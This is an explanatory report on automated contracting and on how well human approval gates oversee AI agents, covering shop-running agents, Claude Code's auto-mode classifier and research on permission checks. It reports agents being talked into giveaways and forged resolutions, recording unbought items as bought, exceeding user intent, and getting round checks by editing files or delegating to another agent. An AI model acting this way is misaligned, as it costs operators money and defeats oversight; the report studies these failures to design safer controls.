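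Article 5 of the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. When a firm lets software sell to customers unattended, both the firm and its customers can therefore enforce the resulting contracts.

Under Article 7, the parties can agree in advance on a procedure for deciding who an automated system's action belongs to. Otherwise, it belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide treats automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own, which is close to what Rivers told Air Canada. To identify the user, a court might ask who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. For a shop's chatbot, that will usually be the shop, even if another company built the software. The shop may have a claim against that company, but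 the Model Law leaves such claims to other law.

Countries can choose whether to adopt Article 8. It stops a customer from relying on an automated action if the firm could not reasonably have expected the action and the customer knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent offers paper at £15.30 a box instead of £18. A customer could easily take this for a 15% promotion, so the wholesaler has to honour it. If the agent offers paper at 18p a box, the customer should realise that something is wrong, and the wholesaler can probably refuse. But if the wholesaler had recorded five such offers in the past month and done nothing about them, it would struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected a sixth, and could lose its protection under Article 8.

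The article's test depends on what the customer should have known, so it is closer to Mance's test than to the majority's. Any agreement between the parties overrides it. The guide mentions trading platforms with rules for reversing erroneous trades, and an exchange that wants this power would be wise to include it in its rules from the start.

The European Law Institute (ELI), an independent body that proposes legal reforms, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants in consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) sets out terms for contracts between businesses, but the institute had not approved them as of the May draft.

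### Project Vend

Air Canada's chatbot gave a wrong answer to an ordinary question, but an agent that can set prices also has to handle customers who bargain. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes what happened when the AI company let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic's partner Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, stocked the shop. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system.

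Employees soon talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and it let others use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. When an employee pointed out that almost all of its customers were getting the 25% staff discount, it said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

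The blog AI Central reports in *AI Runs the Store* that the shop's net worth fell by about $200, from $1,000 to just under $800. The loss is small, but how it arose matters because an agent that accepts a bad argument from one customer will probably accept it from the next, and customers talk to one another. A firm can often treat the error rate in the cost rule for approvals as fairly stable for invoices, but for promises to customers it can rise quickly once people discover which arguments work.

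Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company used newer models and changed much of the setup. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering an item. Its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before quoting either. Prices tended to be higher and waits longer, but the quotes were more realistic. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

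Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, which had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved about eight in nine requests for lenient treatment of customers. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. These cost the shop the whole price rather than part of it, so the fall in discounts alone overstates the supervisor's success.

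Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money despite its supervisor. The supervisor and the agent it oversaw used the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for delivery in January, both were ready to agree until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic gives more credit to the compulsory checks than to the supervisor. The evidence is only suggestive, because the models, tools and instructions all changed, and staff had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

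Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so a person checked its purchases. This check protected the money going to suppliers, but most of the trouble came from what Claudius agreed with customers.

### Later trials of AI shopkeepers

Reporters at The Wall Street Journal also tested the system and were more difficult customers than Anthropic's staff. One persuaded Claudius to make everything free for two hours as an economic experiment. Another then convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy, Futurism reports. According to the newspaper's account, carried by To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all of its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing purposes". The other agent, Cash, stopped the free promotion for a while, but then both agents accepted a forged board resolution. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered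 a live fish* puts the losses at over $1,000 in three weeks.

Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* mentions an $80 limit on orders that Claudius could place by itself. If that is right, either the limit failed or somebody approved the PlayStation, which costs several times as much. Even a working limit on purchases would not stop an agent from setting every price to zero.

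Newer agents seem harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to obtain items for a conference. The agent refused to act on a forged letter from the hotel. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods barely arrived in time. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson doubts that humans could run the vending machine much better, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. He admits that the agents do worse as the business gets more complicated.

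Andon also runs a shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card to run the shop. In Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, an employee says that the thing customers do most consistently is try to barter with Luna. By September the shop was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A human manager might have lost money too, since the rent was $7,500 a month and the shop stocked candles and books.

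### Delivery dates that nobody approves

Firms have used software to make promises to customers for decades without this sort of trouble. When an online shop gives a delivery date, usually nobody has approved it. The software calculates the date from the stock that planners call "available to promise", which is the stock on hand plus expected deliveries, minus what the firm has already promised to others.

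Suppose the wholesaler has 500 boxes of paper, has promised 320 of them and expects 400 more on Tuesday. A customer asks for 250. Only 180 are free today, but 580 will be free once Tuesday's delivery arrives, so the software offers Wednesday. If the customer accepts, it reserves 250 boxes, which leaves 330 for the next customer.

The calculation is safe partly because it relies on a record that the customer can't influence and the selling software can't rewrite at will. Warehouse staff update the stock figure when they scan boxes in and out. Fortune's shopping agent, by contrast, kept its own notes of what it had bought, and the notes were wrong. Air Canada's published policy was a reliable record, but its chatbot's answer didn't match it. In Model Law countries, it isn't a problem if such a record keeps changing, because Article 6 protects contracts whose terms draw on live data.

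The software is also limited to giving a date or no date, and a customer who argues with it will get the same answer. Walmart's negotiating chatbot was similarly safer than Claudius because it could trade only concessions that people had approved. A firm can have a language model talk to customers, provided the model passes on the calculated date unchanged. The checkout should reject any price below the permitted minimum, even if the agent has agreed to it. Ideally, the same check also runs before the agent sends a quote, since a customer may rely on the quote long before reaching the checkout.

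Finally, the loss from an error has to be small, or at least capped. If 30 boxes are damaged, a customer's paper arrives a day late and the wholesaler might give a £20 credit. But the cap has to include the customer's loss as well as the firm's. A person may need to confirm the date for an order like the hospital's air conditioners, even if the calculation is the same.

### Setting a refund limit

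Refunds fit these conditions fairly well. The firm can check the order record, limit the refund to the price paid, and bear the whole cost of any mistake. It still has to decide how large a refund the system may grant without human approval.

The cost rule for approvals gives a starting point for deciding which refunds need review. Suppose 5% of refund requests are unjustified and a reviewer would catch half of them. Each review costs $2 in staff time and $4 for keeping the customer waiting. If reviewers never reject a valid claim, reviewing a refund of size L is worth the cost when 0.05 × 0.5 × L exceeds $6, so the system could grant refunds of up to $240 by itself.

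If customers then learn that the system rarely refuses, and unjustified requests rise to 30%, the threshold falls to $40. A limit based on last year's claims could therefore be six times too high. The firm needs to keep checking a sample of the refunds the system grants. It should also cap the total per customer, because a $40 limit allows someone to claim $400 in ten requests. It should cap the daily total too, in case many customers find the same weakness at once.

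The usual division between the system and people follows from all this. The example below uses a $40 limit.

| Customer's request | Who decides | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The price of a box of paper | System | Published price list |
| A delivery date for 50 boxes | System | Stock available to promise |
| A $25 refund for a damaged box | System | Order record, refund limit and customer's total |
| A $600 refund | Person | Above the limit |
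| A discount for a large order | System if it is on the price list, otherwise a person | Published terms |
| A refund that the policy excludes, after a death in the family | Person | Judgement about an exception |
| A guaranteed date, with a penalty for lateness | Person | Possible loss well above the order's value |

If a request needs a person's approval, that person has to decide before the customer gets an answer. An AI agent that tells a customer "that should be fine" and then asks a manager has already given the customer an answer to rely on, as Air Canada's chatbot did. The agent should say only that a colleague will decide, and by when. That deadline is also a promise, so the system should base it on the staff rota and not offer four o'clock if nobody is working that afternoon.

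## Do human approvers catch the errors?

A rule that sends a $600 refund to a manager protects the firm only if the manager notices when the refund is wrong. The catch rates of 50% and 15% in the examples so far were only illustrations. Few firms know their reviewers' real rates, because an error that a reviewer misses often leaves no trace in the approval record. A firm has to plant errors and count how many the reviewer stops to measure the catch rate properly.

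Some of the best recent evidence comes from programming, where a developer working with an AI agent may answer dozens or hundreds of approval requests a day.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before most of these actions. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode, which replaces these prompts with an automated check, the default for most subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that supported the decision.

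A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

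Of the 1,053 commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, which is enough to complete the table.

| | Check stopped it | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the software check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. The testers stopped about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the check, compared with 15% of those it stopped.

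This greatly changes the result of the cost rule for approvals. In the invoice example, 2% of payments were wrong and each review cost $3. If the clerk caught 13.6% of errors and rejected no correct payments, her review would be worth its cost when an error would lose the firm more than about $1,100. If a check like this one had already examined each payment and she added as little to it as the testers did, that threshold would be about $26,000.

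The testers were also less likely to stop a dangerous command that came later in a session. They stopped about 17% of those that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare testers who saw it early with others who saw it late. The fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the commands near the start, when they had answered few prompts. Some may have brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, and others may not have understood what the command would do.

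### What approval rates can and can't show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click without reading. That may be right, but the approval rate is weak evidence for it. If 5 requests in every 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them and someone who never looked would approve 100%. Users who reject 3% would then be rejecting more requests than the perfect reviewer, but the percentage doesn't show whether they reject the right ones.

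The same users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything Claude Code puts in front of them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it starts to edit. Plans arrive less often than permission prompts, use ordinary language and concern the result the user wants, so users have more reason to read them and more to say about them. However, users probably reject many plans because they wanted something else, not because they saw a danger. Nobody has reported a catch rate for plans.

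Many users also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and Anthropic considers most of these rules broad enough to permit practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users seem to skip prompts more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share is over 40% by a user's 750th session.

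Approval fatigue can therefore weaken a gate in two ways. The approver may keep answering requests but stop reading them, or she may create a pre-approval so broad that the gate no longer holds any action for review. The second is easier for a firm to detect because an administrator can look up the pre-approval setting.

### How the automated check works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read information run immediately, as do edits to files inside the project, since programmers can usually review and reverse those edits later. A second language model, the classifier, allows or blocks most other actions, including commands and web requests, before they run.

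The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because the reasoning that led the agent to a bad action might also persuade the classifier to approve it. It also doesn't receive the web pages and files that the agent has read, which may contain hostile instructions. A human approver usually has no such protection and reads the request as the agent worded it.

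In the version Anthropic describes, the classifier first gives a quick yes or no and is told to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it considers the same material again and reasons step by step. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut that to 0.4%. But the second look also let more bad actions through. Of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the quick answer missed 6.6% and the full process missed 17%. With so few cases, the full process's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

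In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as permission for an action the user hadn't mentioned. For example, a user might write "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might respond with a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, sets a stricter standard. To clear a block, the user must name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, and the approval normally covers only that one action.

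When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason and the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. According to the engineering article, programs running with no user present stop at this point. But according to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

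In this report's terms, auto mode is lights-out automation with an escalation rule. The rule is triggered when the classifier blocks actions. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, it goes ahead and no person hears about it unless something breaks.

### Judging a company's test of its own product

Anthropic was evaluating a product it sells, and it benefits when customers leave the agent running for hours. It published the results in the same article that announced the new default. Its commercial interest alone is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

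The testers were also not working on their own code, and a developer whose own database is at risk may read more carefully than someone paid to take part in a test. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Even if people were three times as careful with their own code, they would stop about 41% of the dangerous commands, less than half of the check's rate.

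A bigger problem is that the task covered only one kind of decision. Each tester judged a single, clearly dangerous command, and Anthropic doesn't describe how varied the commands were. Language models are good at recognising dangerous text, so the result may not apply to refunds, supplier contracts or hospital orders, where the error may be a fact missing from the request.

The experiment also counted only the harmful commands that each side caught. A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%, so a fair comparison must also count the harmless commands each side would have blocked. The 0.4% figure comes from an earlier version and different data.

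Anthropic supports the experiment with an analysis of real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode had the higher rate of harm overall. If the systems flagged 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 1,000 auto sessions, for example, there would be about six harmful sessions per 1,000 under manual approval and seven in auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

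Outside firms did some of the other testing. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Trajectory Labs tried prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without any check, so the test shows almost nothing about what the check adds.

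In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that the check is better than constant prompts. But he notes that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. In his example, an agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests. If the helper steals data, he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could detect this.

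Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people answer one prompt among many, not how well an engineer checks a database migration when she knows it is her only approval that afternoon. The engineering article calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The company has no figure for how many users review this carefully, but the 13.6% suggests that they are a minority.

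### Requests with more than one meaning

Independent researchers got a much less favourable result for the automated check. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests for ordinary maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs, deleting stale copies of code and restarting faulty services. The user's aim was clear, but the exact target or the extent of the job often wasn't. A request might identify the exact job, or it might be as vague as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention", with several similar jobs nearby that belonged to other people.

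For each request, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised. The check let most unauthorised actions through, even among those it examined. It also blocked many actions that the user had authorised.

Part of the problem was that edits inside the project were exempt from the check. When the agent couldn't find the usual tool for deleting stored items, it opened the file that listed them and removed the entries there. This had the same effect as a deletion but didn't trigger the check. The agent had used the most convenient tool it could find and wasn't trying to evade the check.

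Ji and colleagues warn that their figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They also tested the spring 2026 version, before the changes announced in August. They didn't test human reviewers for comparison, so their result doesn't show that people would have done better.

People might catch these errors, at least on this kind of request, because the user who typed "my stale job" knows which job she meant, while the classifier has to infer it. But her knowledge helps only if she reads the approval request. A reviewer approving her two-hundredth action of the day may miss the wrong job number as easily as the testers missed a dangerous command.

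### Harm that the prompt doesn't show

Sometimes even a careful reader can't catch the error. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one project it removes files that the computer can easily recreate, and in another, with an identical approval prompt, it removes the source code and its whole history.

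To measure how much this matters, they built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They then compared several automated approvers. With existing systems, at least 35% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues' own system runs the command in an isolated copy first, lists what changed, and only then decides. Its rate was 7.8%, and it wrongly blocked 1% of the harmless twins. (The comparison included auto mode, but with another company's model as the classifier, so it doesn't measure the product that Anthropic ships.)

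The test involved no people, but a person who sees only the command has the same information as the software that did badly. When a harmful command and a legitimate one look the same, approving both lets the harm through and rejecting both blocks legitimate work. Paying more attention wouldn't help the approver tell them apart. A manager has the same problem when approving "update supplier details" without seeing that the update changes a bank account number.

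In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Some agents wiped whole drives, and others overwrote working code or leaked passwords. Where the report made clear whether recovery was possible, 40% of cases involved permanent loss.

User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports, but most of these were not cases of someone looking at a bad action and approving it. In 80, the user had allowed actions to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action. These add up to 111, so six reports must belong to both groups, which leaves 25 where the prompts were on but uninformative. A typical example is a prompt that shows a one-line command to run a setup script but not what the script contains.

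These reports can't show how often approvers catch errors, because people post about disasters but rarely about bad commands they noticed and rejected. The reports do suggest that reported damage more often involved approval being switched off than a reviewer missing a visible problem. Zhong and colleagues connect the two, arguing that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything.

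### Attention as a limited supply

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, the 2026 paper that treats attention as a budget, examines when asking for more approvals begins to let more errors through. It uses 125 possible actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen because they are hard to judge. The actions include installing an unfamiliar package and running a disguised command that deletes files.

The first difficulty is that reviewers may not agree on which actions are risky. Three reviewers sorted the 125 actions into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

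kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If reviewers would agree 40% of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.52 means that they agreed about 71% of the time, since (0.71 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) is roughly 0.52. Researchers usually describe a kappa of 0.52 as moderate agreement.

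But the three reviewers were AI models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, partly because of the roles the paper's author gave them. The author also assigned the reference labels. The 0.52 is therefore only weak evidence that people would disagree, and it doesn't measure how much they would.

The paper then simulates a reviewer who tires. She catches every dangerous action until she reaches her capacity, which is a set number of reviews. Each review beyond that lowers her catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, she would catch 60% of dangerous actions after 45 reviews and 20% after 65. The paper varies how many actions go to her and counts the dangerous ones that get through, either because nobody reviewed them or because she was too tired to notice.

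| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent to her at the best setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two thirds. The same simulation suggests that an attacker could get a harmful action approved by a firm by hiding it among harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a cautious policy that sends most routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions would give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval.

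The result follows directly from the assumption that the simulated reviewer tires, as the paper acknowledges, so it isn't evidence that real reviewers do. The Claude Code experiment provides some evidence, because the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% as prompts accumulated. But their rate started far lower than the model assumes. Even at her most exhausted, the simulated reviewer catches 20%. Cutting approval requests by a third might slow the decline, but a firm would need to change something else to get much above 17%.

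### Automation bias and the longer record

Long before AI agents, psychologists found that people tend to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing other evidence, which they call automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they did worse on the monitoring task than students without it. They also followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

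Unlike approval fatigue, automation bias can affect the first request of the day. It may explain some of what the testers missed early in their sessions, although Anthropic's experiment wasn't designed to separate the causes. In their research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

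Governments have relied on human review for years. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies do harm because the promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the employee who operates it. He wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

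Green's second argument matters more for a firm: having a reviewer can lead it to use automation it would otherwise have rejected. Suppose a reviewer catches 14% of errors, and the firm would never have let an agent issue $5,000 refunds without her. Her presence has then led the firm to accept the 86% of errors that she misses. If the firm would have used the agent anyway, catching 14% is better than catching none. A board that hears "a person approves every payment" could easily fail to ask how many bad payments that person stops. Green's evidence comes from public policy, however, and companies may not reason in the same way.

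The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses appeared mainly in tasks that required a decision, and combinations did better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate.

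This pattern fits the fact-checking experiment, in which people who saw the AI's view were about a point less accurate than the AI alone. It also fits the case of the manufacturer whose planners improved some of the software's orders, because those planners sometimes knew things the software didn't. But the meta-analysis measured overall performance, mostly in experiments where the person made the final decision and could replace the AI's right answer with a wrong one. An approver who can only accept or reject can block good actions and cause delay, but can't make a bad action worse. The average loss in those experiments therefore isn't an estimate of the loss from adding an approval gate.

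### What approval provides when it catches little

A firm may keep an approver for other reasons, most commonly so that somebody is responsible. If a payment goes wrong, the firm can look up who approved it and ask them about it.

Suppose a clerk approves 480 payments a day, one a minute, and 2% of them are wrong. If she caught errors at the testers' rate of 13.6%, she would stop one or two of the nine or ten wrong payments and approve about eight. After a month of 20 working days, she would be on record as having approved about 166 wrong payments. The firm could discipline her for any of them, but a replacement given the same minute per payment would probably do no better. Similarly, when an insurer's doctors sign denials of claims in bulk, a signature identifies the doctor but is little evidence that she considered the case.

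Making someone responsible is more useful if they can change the outcome. A manager in charge of the payment software can do that without approving individual payments, as long as she sees its error rate and can switch it off. Paying her for an hour a day also costs much less than paying for 480 reviews at $3 each, which comes to $1,440. It is worth having a named person responsible, but that is a poor argument for requiring human approval of every action.

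The argument for human approval is stronger when decisions are few and large. A director who signs one warehouse lease a month has time to read it, and knowing that she will have to explain it if it goes badly may make her more careful. This probably has less effect on someone who clicks through hundreds of requests, since she can't give each one that much care.

Approval also lets people steer the agent. Many of the 39% of plans that users reject may contain nothing dangerous, but rejecting a plan lets the user redirect the agent towards what she wanted before it spends an hour on the wrong approach. Catch rates don't measure this benefit. Permission prompts for single commands seem to provide much less of it, since people rarely reject them.

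The delay caused by a gate can occasionally be useful by itself. A customer may cancel an order while it waits for approval, or a colleague may notice a mistake. But a firm can get the same benefit from a period for objections, like the one suggested for the air-conditioner shortage, without paying anyone to approve each decision.

Finally, a firm can learn from its record of approvals, as the manufacturer's model learned from its planners' corrections, but careless approvals make that record misleading. If Anthropic had used its testers' decisions as training labels, 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would have been labelled acceptable. Software trained on those labels would learn to approve commands that reviewers should have stopped.

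## How is a working approval process built?

Much of the weakness of human approval comes from giving approvers too many requests and too little information about each one. A firm can change both when it designs the process.

Suppose the wholesaler now has 50 AI agents that order stock, write to suppliers and answer customers. Each takes 20 actions an hour, so together they take 1,000. The firm has to decide which of these actions wait for a person, what exactly that person approves, and what happens if she doesn't reply.

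### Sorting the actions

The simplest scheme sorts actions into forbidden, pre-approved and held for a person. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* gives forbidding rules absolute priority, which settles conflicts between rules. Suppose the wholesaler pre-approves orders below £10,000 to existing suppliers but forbids orders to any supplier whose bank details changed this week. A £400 order to an existing supplier with new bank details fits both rules, so the software should block it. An action that fits neither rule goes to a person, so a kind of action nobody anticipated can't run unseen.

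OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate websites and programs through the screen, has a similar scheme.

| Level | What happens | Some of OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | The user takes over from the agent | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning |
| Confirmation every time | The agent stops just before the action and asks | Deleting data, sending a message, making a payment, changing who can see a file |
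| Pre-approval | The agent goes ahead if the user's first instructions explicitly allowed it | Logging in to a site the user named, uploading a file, renaming a file |

The hand-off level is useful for actions that people can take but agents shouldn't. The wholesaler, for example, has to enter new suppliers' bank details, and an employee can do this instead of an agent.

OpenAI's guide sorts actions mainly by kind, so a £5 payment and a £50,000 payment get the same treatment. The *Operator System Card* says that for Operator, an earlier agent, OpenAI also considered how much harm an action could do and how easily it could be reversed. Its example is an agent that buys the wrong pair of shoes, which annoys the customer but does little lasting damage. A firm can combine both approaches by sorting actions by kind first and then setting limits on the amount.

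People who work with agents set broadly similar limits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, while 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files and 56.1% would never give one administrator rights. OpenAI accepts pre-approval for a specific use of sensitive data, but 61.7% of respondents would never let an agent have such data. The researchers recruited respondents through contacts and social media, so the percentages may not hold for practitioners in general.

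Rules should describe the effect of an action, whichever tool the agent uses. Otherwise an agent that can't delete a stored item may edit the file that lists it, as Claude Code did in the tests by Ji and colleagues. An agent can also get around a rule by passing the job to a second agent that has the permission it lacks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes this case, in which the second agent treats the request as authorised. The remedy is to check authority at every restricted action and to give the second agent only the permissions its task requires.

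### Approving an action, a plan, a result or a rule

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons as of April 2026. Fifteen of the agent products ask for approval while the agent is working, and most of those ask about one command or call at a time.

A firm can instead ask for approval of a plan. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan before it starts work and to approve the finished code changes before they take effect. At the wholesaler, a plan might be to restock the eastern warehouse from existing suppliers for less than £30,000. One approval could then cover several orders, and the buyer would see what they were for. People also seem to give plans more thought, since Claude Code's users reject them far more often than they reject permission prompts.

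The agent may depart from an approved plan, for example by looking for another supplier if the usual one has no paper. The software therefore has to compare each restricted action with the plan and hold any that the plan doesn't cover.

OpenAI advises developers to let the agent do as much safe work as it can and ask for approval immediately before the risky step. The agent may combine several imminent, well-defined risky steps in one request, but shouldn't include vague future ones. An approver who is asked late has more facts, but a late request can waste a lot of work. If an agent misreads a discount and then drafts 40 letters to suppliers, the buyer discovers the mistake only after all 40 are written. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during the task to a single one at the end. The wholesaler could have the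 agent ask for approval of the first letter, and then of the batch.

A budget needs even less reading. The wholesaler might let an agent spend £2,000 a week on faster freight without asking about each lorry. The agent could still waste the £2,000, and a budget doesn't limit what it writes in an email, so budgets suit actions where money is the main thing at risk.

The broadest form of approval is a policy that pre-approves a whole class of actions. IT departments do this when they classify a routine, low-risk system change as a "standard change".

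Policies save the most work, but people may not write good ones. In an experiment by Yan, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote policies based on the consequences of actions. The policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. Participants also set most of their standing rules to "ask", so they still had to decide when the agent was about to act, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. Language models can also write the rules, but Wang and colleagues report that one system that does this produced only about 71% of the rules it should have.

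This result is discouraging for firms that want each employee to write rules for a personal agent. Its implications are less clear for a policy like Walmart's, which several departments worked out together for one narrow type of contract.

Many policies begin when a user clicks "always allow". According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, the company's coding agent, Codex, asks before it uses each program, and the user can choose "always allow" and later withdraw it. Wang and colleagues point out that these clicks widen an agent's permissions over time, and that no product they studied has a principled way to narrow them again. Letting permissions expire would help. For example, if the buyer lets an agent write to a supplier during a negotiation, that permission could end when the negotiation does.

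### Choosing the approver

In OpenAI's computer-use design, the user who gives the agent its task also approves its actions. She knows what she wanted, so she may notice an action that doesn't fit. But she can't give her own request the independent check that a bank's checker gives the maker's. For a payment above £5,000, the wholesaler could ask the buyer to confirm that the agent ordered the right goods, and someone in finance to release the money.

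The firm also has to decide who may change the approval rules. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes agents that need human approval by default for actions that write data, although an agent's author can configure this. The author presumably wants the agent to run smoothly and may find the approval requests a nuisance. A firm could let authors add approval requirements freely but require someone else's agreement to remove one.

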